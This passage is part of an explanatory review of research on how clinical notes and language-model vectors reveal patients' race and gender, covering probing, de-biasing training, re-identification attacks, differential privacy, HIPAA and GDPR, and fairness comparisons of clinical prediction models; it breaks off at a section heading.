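Adam and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific papers, to predict race from individual notes. In one case, the prediction changed from Black to White when they added a sentence describing the family as "loving and caring". They report several such reversals, but not how often positive descriptions had no effect.

### What physicians could see in the same notes

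Adam and colleagues then asked 42 physicians to judge race from ten of the edited Boston notes, five of them about Black patients. The physicians got 54% of the 420 answers right. They were right 70% of the time for White patients but only 37% for Black patients, probably because they tended to guess "White" when unsure. They described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Of the 43 answers where they claimed to have "some idea", 40% were right.

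This is weaker evidence that models outperform doctors than it seems. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so the model also did no better than chance on these ten notes. The best model also had an average of 24 notes per patient in Boston, whereas the physicians judged each patient from a single note.

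The survey better supports a narrower conclusion about supervision. If a hospital's software highlights the words behind a recommendation so that a doctor can check them for racial bias, a doctor who cannot connect "reddened" or "husband" with race would not notice that the words were standing in for it.

### Training a treatment model on the edited notes

To test whether such clues could do harm, Adam and colleagues paired invented treatment decisions with real notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from Boston. They randomly assigned half of the patients a simulated condition that called for treatment, such as severe pain, and made treatment less common among eligible Black patients. At the 10-point setting, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received treatment.

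Next they trained logistic regression to predict who received the treatment. Its inputs were the edited notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not the race field. Averaged over 100 runs, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients when the training data had a 10-point gap, and nearly 10 points less often when the gap was 30 points.

Because the condition was random, a model without the notes would have treated both groups alike, so the gap must come from racial clues in the text. The model reproduced about a third of the bias, and the rest presumably disappeared because the notes reveal race imperfectly. The size of the effect might differ in practice because real notes also contain medical reasons for treating one patient and not another, and a model could rely on those instead.

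### Race in a language model's stored vectors

Newer software often uses a language model to draft summaries of notes. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each one, which in the models discussed here is a list of thousands of numbers. A hospital may keep some vectors afterward, for example to search past cases or monitor the software, and may give more people access to them than to the notes. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with only the vectors could work out a patient's recorded race.

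They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write the "Brief Hospital Course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. The input was the rest of the discharge note, cut to at most 4,000 characters. They withheld the race field but don't describe removing mentions of race from the text. These documents rarely mention race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found it stated in only 4.3% of their sample of MIMIC discharge summaries.

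Liu and colleagues examined two kinds of vectors that a hospital might store. The last-token vector is the model's state just before it starts writing. The averaged vector is the mean of all the input tokens' vectors. For each kind, they trained probes on 20,000 notes to classify patients as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other, then tested them on 2,500 notes from different patients. Each group had the same number of notes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

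The probes were right about 23% of the time with the last-token vector and 32% with the averaged vector. Liu and colleagues suggest that information about race is spread over many tokens and that averaging combines it. The last-token vector mainly serves to predict the first word of the summary, so it may retain less of this information.

### Training the signal away

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove race from the last-token vector with a method they call SurfaceLoRA. While the model practises writing summaries, a small classifier tries to predict race from the vector. Training improves the classifier but changes the language model in the opposite direction, so that its vectors become less useful for predicting race. The language model is trained to minimise

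error in the summaries − λ × the classifier's error on race

where λ sets how much hiding race counts. The table gives accuracies for the version with λ = 0.02 that they selected, trained for 1,200 steps. For the vectors, the figures come from a linear probe. For the summaries, they come from a separate language model trained to predict race from text.

| Material used to predict race | Original model | After SurfaceLoRA |
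|---|---|---|
| Last-token vector | about 0.23 | 0.203 |
| Averaged vector | about 0.32 | about 0.32 |
| Summaries written by the model | 0.306 | 0.299 |
| Summaries written by doctors | 0.298 | unchanged |

The last-token result is fragile. The accuracy of 0.203 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.188 to 0.219, which includes chance. But the same version of the model scored 0.223 on the validation notes used to select it, compared with 0.229 for a version trained with λ set to zero, and after another 800 training steps, accuracy on the test notes rose back to 0.227. Some of the apparent protection is therefore probably luck in one set of 2,500 notes. Versions built on Qwen 2.5, another language model, and on a differently assembled set of emergency records also ended near 0.20, which supports the method. However, the emergency test had only 1,210 notes, and the version without protection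 scored just 0.212 there.

Targeting the averaged vector during training did not work. No version scored below 0.308 on the validation notes, even when trained against a stronger classifier.

A program could predict race from the treated model's summaries about as well as from summaries written by doctors, even though fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a racial or ethnic group. The clues are probably in the medical and social content, such as other illnesses, medicines and living arrangements. Raising λ to 0.50 cut the accuracy of these predictions to 0.204, but the resulting summaries were useless because they shared no medical terms with the doctors' versions.

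Instructing the model did not work as well as training it. When Liu and colleagues told the original model to stay neutral about demographic matters, race could still be predicted from the last-token vector 23% of the time. As an odd side effect, 46% of the summaries now contained a general word such as "race" or "ethnicity", though almost none named an actual group.

### The same test for gender

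In the appendix, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded gender, using equal numbers of men and women so that guessing would be right half the time. The probe predicted gender correctly from the last-token vector for 76.9% of notes before treatment and about 70% after. Its accuracy from the averaged vector was 99.7% before treatment and 99.5% after.

The near-perfect accuracy for gender is unsurprising, because the dataset includes only notes with a "Sex" section and clinical notes often use "he" and "she". The averaged vector may have done little more than preserve these explicit mentions. Gender is therefore much harder to hide than race unless someone edits the text.

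### What a balanced test hides

Equal groups make guessing easy to recognise, but they don't show how the probe would perform on an ordinary set of notes. In the full collection of 239,467 notes, 71.7% belonged to White patients.

The table gives rough estimates of how reliable the averaged-vector probe's answers would be in that full collection. It assumes that the probe classifies 32% of each group correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four groups.

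| Probe's answer | Group's share of all notes | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71.7% | 83% |
| Black | 15.4% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 5.6% | 10% |
| Other | 4.0% | 7% |
| Asian | 3.3% | 6% |

About 63% of the patients the probe labeled Black would be White. An attacker who knew the hospital's racial mix would therefore guess correctly most often by ignoring the probe and assuming every patient was White.

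The averages may also hide large differences between groups. A probe that recognised 80% of Asian patients and only 20% of each other group would also score 0.32. This could happen if many Asian patients' notes mentioned a Mandarin interpreter. Those patients would have little privacy, although the average would look close to guessing. A hospital deciding whether to store the vectors would learn more from the accuracy for each group and for the probe's most confident answers.

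The results for stored vectors also aren't directly comparable to Adam and colleagues' AUC of 0.83, which came from telling two groups apart using all the nursing notes from a stay. Several days of nursing notes give a program many more chances to find a clue than a few thousand characters of a discharge note. The closest comparison is the program that predicted race from the model's summaries, whose accuracy of about 0.30 corresponded to an average AUC of about 0.62.

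These experiments used simple probes and small language models, so a stronger program with access to the whole record might score higher. Even a correct prediction of race would not reveal the patient's name, which would take a separate attack.

### Whether models use what a probe finds

A probe cannot show whether a model relies on race, so Ahsan and Wallace changed a model's internal values and checked how its answers changed. They worked with two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the values into components, as Antal and colleagues did for their model of diagnosis codes. They then looked for the component that best distinguished Black from White patients in MIMIC discharge summaries.

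That single component had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded strongly to "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

Ahsan and Wallace next raised the component artificially while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays, and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a component linked to White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and increased it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason, so reading them would not have exposed the effect.

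The intervention was much stronger than anything an ordinary note would cause, and the prompt required the model to state the patient's race before answering. The test therefore shows that the models connect race with violence, but not how often this connection changes an answer in normal use. When the smaller model was asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, a simple task, switching the component off reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. Switching it off did not reliably reduce bias in tasks based on real notes.

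Clues that only imply race can mean different things in different places. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on three language models using sentences from MIMIC notes. Some sentences stated race, and others only mentioned a language or country of origin. They then found the words closest to what each probe had learned. For sentences that only implied race, these included "Russian" and "Moscow" for the White category and "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for the Black category.

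These words match the immigrant communities that a Boston hospital serves, and "Russian" was also among the strongest clues in the nursing notes that a patient was White. A probe trained there could mislead in a city where most Black patients were born in the United States and few White patients speak Russian. The sentences all came from one hospital. They included only three patients recorded as Native American, so Hu and colleagues had to exclude that group from the clinical test.

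### Recovering race from notes on purpose

Researchers can use these clues to fill in missing race entries instead of trying to remove them. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues aimed to do this in *Integration of fairness-awareness into clinical language processing models* (*Communications Medicine*, February 2026), the study behind the researcher's account on Springer Nature Communities.

UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary from the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works, describes how the team compared two ways of reading a patient's notes. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, read the text as one sequence. A hierarchical convolutional network builds up from sentences to notes and from notes to visits. The hierarchical network predicted race more accurately, and its errors differed less between racial groups. Some of the other models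 tended to give everyone the most common label.

The team also added a training penalty for differences in error rates between racial groups. The penalty considerably narrowed the gaps for some transformers, particularly those with large initial gaps. For other models, it lowered accuracy or made training unstable. Even where the gap between races shrank, differences remained among patients grouped by race, sex and age together.

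Small group sizes only partly explained the gaps, which also followed differences in how much clinicians wrote about patients and how explicit they were. This limits what a better model can achieve, because it cannot extract details that nobody wrote down. Estimates of missing race entries are therefore likely to be worst for the patients whose notes contain the least information.

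## Simulated attacks on patients' privacy, and what the law protects

Putting a name to a record, which none of the experiments so far did, takes a linkage attack. The attacker first uses the rest of the record to infer facts that the hospital removed, such as the patient's sex or neighbourhood. They then search an outside list that includes names, such as a voter roll, for people who match those facts. If only one person matches, the attacker has a name, but if 40 match, a random pick has a 1 in 40 chance of being right.

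The best-known linkage attack needed only the second stage. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a file without names, because the file still listed sex, birth date and ZIP code. In 2000 she estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of these three facts. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

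Both figures are high because of the full birth date. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations. If 10,000 people live in a ZIP code and their birth dates are spread evenly, about 84% of them are the only person there with their combination. With 30,000 residents, about 60% are.

An attacker may not need demographic facts if other details of the hospital stay are public. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, cite a test on Washington State discharge records that listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each.

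### What race adds to a search

Suppose an attacker has narrowed a record down to 1,000 possible patients, with the same racial mix as the 2015 experiment's sample of 20,000. The table shows how many remain if the attacker also knows the patient's recorded race.

| Recorded race | Candidates left | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Caucasian | 761 | 0.13% |
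| African American | 199 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 18 | 5.6% |
| Other | 15 | 6.7% |
| Asian | 7 | 14% |

Knowing that a patient is Caucasian hardly helps an attacker, but knowing that a patient is Asian narrows the sample to seven people and makes a random pick 143 times as likely to be right. Adding the patient's sex would cut the seven to three or four. In that sample, no program predicted the label "Asian" more accurately than the constant baseline, which never assigns it. The patients whose race is hardest to predict are therefore also the most exposed when a prediction is right.

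The attacker also has to know that the prediction is right. In the earlier example, which involved a group this small, only about 2% of the program's flags were correct. An attacker who trusted such a flag and picked one of the seven Asian candidates would succeed about 0.3% of the time. That is better than 0.1% but far below the 14% chance of picking the right candidate when the flag is correct. The danger to small groups comes from records with a near-certain clue, such as an entry for the patient's language.

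Suppose an attacker knows the race of all 1,000 patients and uses it to pick one candidate for each record. On average, one of the 761 picks for Caucasian patients will be right, as will one of the 199 for African American patients and one for each of the other three groups, for a total of five. This average equals the number of groups, whatever their sizes, so it would still be five in a pool of a million people with the same five groups.

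### An attack on 222,949 hospital notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, carried out both stages on notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients and removed the identifiers with Philter, a program developed at the University of California, San Francisco. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to infer six facts from what was left:

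- the patient's sex;
- the borough where the patient lived, or "other";
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021;
- the month of the note;
- whether the patient's area had an above-median or below-median income;
- whether the patient's insurance was public or private.

These facts substitute for Sweeney's three. The note's date and any mention of the patient's age give a rough birth date, and the borough, income and insurance are clues to the ZIP code. Race was not one of the six.

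The model identified sex correctly for more than 99.7% of the test notes, probably from pronouns. It did worst on the month, though still slightly better than guessing. For the borough, its AUC was 0.78 with the de-identified notes and 0.83 with the original ones, so removing the identifiers only slightly weakened its predictions. When the model had only the patient's diagnosis, the AUC was 0.59. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a leak of identity, but it means the diagnosis is only a weak clue to which part of New York someone lives in.

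For the second stage, they searched a list of patients for people who matched the predictions. The search could allow more than one value for each fact, for example Brooklyn or Queens. Allowing more values makes it likelier that the real patient is among the matches, but it also leaves more people to choose from. The chance of naming the right patient is

share of searches that include the patient × 1 / number of people who match

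For example, if a search included the right patient 34% of the time and returned 100 people, the chance of picking the right patient at random from the results would be 0.34%. Jiang and colleagues tried all 5,760 combinations of how many values to allow for each of the six facts. The best combination named the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from guessing the most common values, which was 0.0091%.

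The simulated attacker had a large advantage, because the list contained every patient along with all six facts. A voter roll gives names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not when someone went to hospital or how they paid. Jiang and colleagues argue that their figure is still conservative, since a real attacker could use social media to narrow the candidates and a much stronger model than BERT. Both points are fair, but the study doesn't measure either effect.

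If the list recorded race in five categories, even perfect race predictions would have multiplied the attacker's correct picks by at most five. Predictions as uncertain as those in the earlier experiments would have helped much less on average, though more for the few patients whose race is almost explicit in their notes.

### Do 800,000 Americans face this risk?

Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and write that accepting it would expose over 800,000 people. (The product is about 945,000.) But the rate depends on the length of the list, so it does not apply to a larger population.

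In the pool of 1,000, a baseline attacker who always guesses "Caucasian" is right about race 76.1% of the time and then has a 1 in 761 chance of picking the right person, for an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. In general, an attacker who guesses the most common values has a chance of success equal to 1 divided by the number of people on the list. A baseline success rate of 0.0091% therefore implies a list of about 11,000 people, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 17,000 patients in the simulated attack.

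If that list instead held 278 million people with the same mix of facts, each search would return about 25,000 times as many people, and the chance of picking the right one would fall by the same factor. If the model still did 37 times better than the baseline, the attacker would pick the right person for 37 patients nationwide. Even perfect predictions could not produce 800,000 correct picks, because the six facts form only 5,760 combinations and each yields one correct pick on average. These calculations are not in the paper.

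The estimate of 800,000 would make sense if the attacker had about 25,000 separate lists of 11,000 patients and knew which list each note came from. An attacker could plausibly have that information for a single hospital, but not for the whole country. Researchers usually know which hospital a dataset comes from, and criminals do steal patient lists. A national attacker might also use facts the study did not test, such as the patient's state or city, so the figure of 37 is not a forecast either.

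Even within one hospital, the attacker would be wrong about 293 times for each correct name and could not tell which name was correct. Some patients can still be at high risk when the average risk is this low. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a limit of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, for the risk of identifying a patient, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). The average in the New York attack is far below that limit, but the risk from a note that narrowed the search to three people would be well above it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes checking each document separately. A simulated attacker lists possible patients for each document so that the list contains the real patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the hospital withholds or edits any document whose list is too short.

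### What differential privacy guarantees

Privacy researchers disagree about whether inferring a patient's race violates the patient's privacy if the attacker never learns a name, or learns nothing that depends on the patient's own data. Much of the disagreement is about differential privacy, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes as a technology that measures the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset".

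Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that computes something from data, such as a table of averages or a trained model. The procedure adds random noise, so that its output would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here M is the procedure, δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with a smaller ε giving stronger protection. If someone thinks there is an even chance that a patient's record was in the data, then, ignoring δ, seeing the output can raise that chance to at most 73% when ε is 1 and 97% when ε is 3.54.

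The guarantee weakens for groups. When two datasets differ in ten people's records, the factor becomes e^(10ε), and for thousands of people it sets no useful limit. This is deliberate, because it lets researchers learn patterns that many patients share. For example, a differentially private procedure can still reveal the link between sickle cell disease and being recorded as Black, because the link appears across thousands of patients' records.

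Differential privacy protects against models that memorise individual patients. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 identifiable notes from American family doctors, without differential privacy. They then tried to make the model reveal sensitive diagnoses. Given only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, it did no better than chance at identifying them. Given the patient's name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and clinic, it had an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

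Ronaghi and colleagues tested whether such answers came from memorized training data by comparing the model's performance on patients whose notes were in that data with its performance on similar patients whose notes were not. If the model does better on the first group, it has retained information about those particular patients. Differential privacy limits this difference in performance.

Differential privacy can make models much less accurate. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They limited how much any one example could change the model at each step, then added noise. A simple model for predicting death had an AUC of 0.82 without protection and 0.60 with ε at 3.54. The training data from Black patients also became less useful for predictions about other Black patients, because the noise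 hides patterns found in few people more than patterns found in many. These results are from 2020 and a fairly small dataset, so they don't show how much accuracy the best current methods lose.

### Is inferring race a privacy violation?

When the US Census Bureau was about to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, a paper by Kenny and colleagues questioned how well it worked. They used BISG, the surname and address method, to predict the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters. The predictions were as accurate with the protected census data as with the 2010 data, and the paper concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. In 2021 ten researchers, including Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in response that this kind of statistical inference is not a privacy violation.

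Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) reply in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* with the example of a smoker, Mr S. Medical research has found that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The researchers did not violate his privacy, since they may have made the discovery before he was born. Similarly, BISG applies a general relationship between names, places and race, and its prediction for a person can change when that person moves house. On this view, the census result showed that the system worked, because it preserved the general pattern while protecting each person's answers.

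*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) contrasts two ways of judging whether a data release protects privacy. The older one compares what an attacker knows about someone before and after the release. Under that test, discovering that smoking causes cancer violates every smoker's privacy. Differential privacy instead compares what an attacker could learn with and without one person's record in the data.

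In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang challenge the assumption that learning about one person from other people's records is harmless, arguing that an inference that is accurate enough can disclose private information. They study how much answers that satisfy differential privacy can disclose in this way. If an employer correctly infers a condition that someone has kept secret, it makes little difference to that person that the employer learned the pattern from strangers.

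### A test of attribute inference against imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) measured how much a trained model helps an attacker infer a missing attribute, compared with ordinary imputation from similar data. Jayaraman and Evans used 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. They trained a neural network on 50,000 of these to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. They then gave the attacker 10,000 of the training records with ethnicity removed, and the attacker had to find the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic.

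About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so about 28% of random picks would be right. The attacker also had some complete records of other patients to learn from. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were right. In the second column, the attacker had only the other patients' complete records. In the other two, the attacker made the picks by reading the network's internal values.

| Complete records available to the attacker | Imputation, no access to the network | Internal values of the network | Internal values, network trained with differential privacy |
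|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% | 48% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker did better without the network. Combining the two sources raised the figure to 64%, a difference within the margin of error. An attacker with only 50 or 500 records gained a lot from the network, because the network had already learned from 50,000 patients how ethnicity relates to the rest of a record. Attackers who could only query the network gained little beyond imputation.

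Two results suggest that the network was revealing general patterns rather than facts about the patients it had learned from. With differential privacy, the attack was about as successful on patients outside the training data (48%) as on those in it (49%). Jayaraman and Evans also identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom the network exposed but imputation missed. When they removed these patients from the training data and retrained the network, 23 were still exposed, along with 11 others.

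Differential privacy with ε at 1 left the attack almost unchanged, as the table shows, even though it cut the network's accuracy on surgical procedures from 46% to 30%. The guarantee held, but it limits what the network reveals about whether a given patient was in the data, and the attack did not depend on that.

The experiment also shows that average accuracy can understate the risk to some patients. In a separate comparison on the same data, imputation was right about ethnicity for 72% of patients, no better than always answering "not Hispanic". But 62 of its 100 most confident picks were right. The programs in the 2015 experiment, which barely beat their baseline, might also have been reliable for a few patients.

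Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position in the dispute. They see no added risk in releasing a model if anyone can already learn the pattern from public data, but if the data behind the pattern are private, the model gives attackers something they lacked. Patients who worry that a model will memorise their record can refuse to contribute it, but refusing does not stop the model from learning the pattern from other people's records.

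### Why a released record is different

The argument about Mr S assumes that the attacker already knows he smokes. With hospital records, the attacker often has the blood tests and prescriptions only because the hospital released them. The patient in the invented example could not have stopped anyone from training a classifier on other people's records, but nobody could have applied it to her if the hospital had kept her record private. The inference therefore depends on her data, even though training the classifier does not. Inferences from the stored vectors described earlier also depend on the patient's data, because a language model computes each vector from one patient's note.

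Differential privacy cannot settle this case, because a hospital that publishes real patient records without noise is not using it, even if it removes the names. To get the guarantee, the hospital could publish only noisy statistics or artificial records generated by a differentially private program. Either would stop an attacker from running a classifier on a real patient's published file, but someone who obtained the file another way could still use patterns in the published data to infer the patient's race.

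### De-identification under HIPAA

In the United States, the main rule for medical data is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their data and the contractors of all three. It restricts how they use health information only when that information identifies a patient. The section *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the online federal code (current to July 2026) lists the conditions for treating data as de-identified. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, explains the two methods of de-identification.

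Safe Harbor requires removing 18 kinds of identifier about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include:

- names, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers;
- every part of an address smaller than a state, though the first three digits of the ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- every date tied to the patient, except the year;
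- ages over 89, which become "90 or older";
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. According to the guidance, merely knowing about studies such as the New York attack does not count as actual knowledge.

Race and sex are not on the list, so a hospital can publish both under Safe Harbor. A hospital that deletes them does more than the rule requires, and it breaks no rule if a classifier can recover them. The list is a response to attacks like Sweeney's, and it removes two of the three facts she used.

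Removing every identifier on the list is difficult. Palacios and colleagues compared de-identification programs on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built programs found 76% and 80% of them, although one ran without the list of patient details it normally uses. The best general language model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96%. The language models also removed 414 items that the staff had not marked, such as local abbreviations for the hospital. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be genuine identifiers.

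Expert determination is the alternative to Safe Harbor. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert must consider whether the expected recipient could identify patients by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical limit for the risk. An expert could reasonably include predicted race and sex when estimating it, and a simulated attack on the hospital's own data would be useful evidence.

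HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains after either de-identification method, but the Privacy Rule no longer applies to data once they are de-identified. If the hospital itself re-identifies a patient, the information becomes protected again. An outsider who infers that an unnamed patient is Black has not broken the rule, because it concerns patients' identities and doesn't govern most outsiders.

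### Inferred race under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, whoever holds it, with exceptions such as purely private use. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", as well as data about health, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research with safeguards. A separate, narrow exception in EU law allows such processing to detect bias in some AI systems. Sex is not on the Article 9 list, so a field containing only "F" is ordinary personal data.

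The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that Article 9 also covers information that people can infer:

- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The names could indirectly reveal an official's sexual orientation, so the court held that publishing them fell under Article 9.
- In 2023, in a case about Meta's tracking of its users, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
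- In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer might be buying the medicine for someone else. A degree of probability was enough.

None of these cases was about race, but their reasoning probably extends to it. If a company ran a classifier on the records of identifiable patients and labelled some of them Black, it would be processing data that reveal racial origin, even where the label was wrong. Arguing that the classifier had learned only general patterns from other people would not help the company. On this point EU law is closer to Han and Wang than to Bun and colleagues.

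The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and the test is whether anyone could identify the person by means that they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation has no list of fields whose removal makes data anonymous, so a file that satisfies Safe Harbor may still count as personal data in the EU. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the same coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the regulation.

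An attacker who infers the race of a patient who cannot be identified may therefore fall outside the GDPR as well as HIPAA. The GDPR does cover a hospital that estimates missing race entries for its own patients, even if it publishes only group totals, because the hospital can identify those patients. The hospital needs an exception under Article 9 before it starts estimating.

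## Comparisons of clinical models with and without race and gender

A clinical model trained without the race and gender fields still receives many clues to both. How much this matters to patients depends on whether the model treats equally ill people differently because of those clues.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

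| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The data contain clues to race | Train a classifier on the data and score it on new patients |
| The model's internal values contain clues to race | Train a probe on those values, and compare it with a probe on an untrained copy of the model |
| The model's decisions depend on race | Change the race, or the internal values that represent it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes |

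A high AUC for predicting race shows that the data or a model's internal values contain information about race, but not that the model's risk scores depend on it. Suppose two models each reduce a patient to two numbers: *u*, which is 1 for patients recorded as Black and 0 for patients recorded as White, and *v*, which measures how ill the patient is. The first model's risk score is *v*, and the second's is *v* − 0.3*u*. A probe would predict race perfectly from either model's internal values, with an AUC of 1.0, but only the second model gives Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

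It is unclear whether the intensive-care models that Liao and Voldman probed use race and gender to predict death or organ failure, because nobody changed the models' internal values to see whether the predictions would change.

A decision that depends on a clue to race can be sound. For example, a model that predicts painful crises has to account for sickle cell disease, although the diagnosis is also a clue to a patient's race. Ignoring it would harm the patients who have the disease. Researchers who find that a decision depends on such a clue therefore also need evidence about patients' needs or outcomes to show that the decision is unfair.

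### Predicting emergency admissions with and without race

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two neural networks to predict whether the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data would admit an emergency patient. Both networks received the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, time and means of arrival, and the triage nurse's urgency rating, and one also received recorded race. They trained the networks on 70% of 376,211 visits and tested them on the other 30%.

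Two networks can disagree just because their training started from different random weights. Licoppe and colleagues therefore gave both networks the same starting weights, apart from the extra ones for race, and trained them on the records in the same order. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the predictions.

Adding race hardly changed overall performance. The AUC was 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it, and both networks were right for 76.8% of visits. The results for each group were less stable.

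| Recorded race | Patients admitted | Average change in predicted probability when race is added | Admissions predicted, without race | Admissions predicted, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | +1.9 points | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.4% | −3.1 points | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | −5.0 points | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| Other | 30.2% | −1.0 points | 58.4% | 55.2% |

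In the test data, the network with race missed about 730 more admissions of Black patients than the network without it, but wrongly predicted admission for about 770 fewer Black patients. These changes almost cancelled out, so the two networks had nearly the same accuracy.

To check that the race field was responsible, Licoppe and colleagues retrained the networks on data with equal numbers from each group. Race still raised predictions by 3.2 points for White patients and lowered them by 1.5 points for Black patients and 3.0 points for Hispanic patients. When they then shuffled the race labels among patients, the average change was at most 0.8 points for any group.

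The original shifts for White, Black and Hispanic patients were reported as large, based on Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. The reported figures imply standard deviations of only 2 to 4 percentage points, but the probability of admission must vary much more than that between a patient with a sprained ankle and one with a stroke. The shifts were consistent, but most were small for any one patient, and they mattered mainly for patients close to the cut-off.

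It is harder to say which network was better for patients. Both learned to predict whether patients were admitted, which depended on doctors' decisions and sometimes on patients insisting on or refusing admission. Black patients may have gone home more often because their illnesses were milder in ways the inputs did not capture, in which case including race made the predictions more accurate. Or doctors may have sent home Black patients who needed admission, in which case the network learned to repeat the mistake. Data on who returned or died soon after going home would help distinguish these explanations.

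The network without race also identified a smaller share of Black patients' admissions than of White patients' (53.5% against 64.7%). This gap does not prove that the network inferred race. When fewer members of a group are at high risk, a smaller share of its admitted patients will be above any single risk cut-off, even if the network ignores race.

### Gaps in models that never received race

Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, built a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from the sequence of events in a patient's notes, without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. They tested it on patients from MIMIC and a private hospital, and matched those who developed diabetes to similar patients who did not, so that differences in diabetes rates between groups would have little effect.

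The model's predictions still differed between some groups. In the MIMIC test, it flagged Asian patients 34 percentage points less often than everyone else. Among patients who later developed diabetes, the gap was 37 points. Both figures are very uncertain because the test set had only 291 patients, few of them Asian. In the private hospital's test set of 712 patients, the model flagged Hispanic patients 12 points less often than others.

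Giving a model the demographic details did not reliably help either. When Chaturvedi and colleagues added them to the prompts of language models, the gaps between genders and races widened at the private hospital. In MIMIC, the gender gap narrowed, but predictions shifted toward diabetes, particularly for Asian patients. They also gave Llama 3.1, the open model that Liu and colleagues used for summaries, a single fact such as a patient's race and asked about diabetes risk. Some of its answers correctly described diabetes as more common in Black and Hispanic Americans, while others described it as more common in White Americans.

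### Changing race and gender inside a language model

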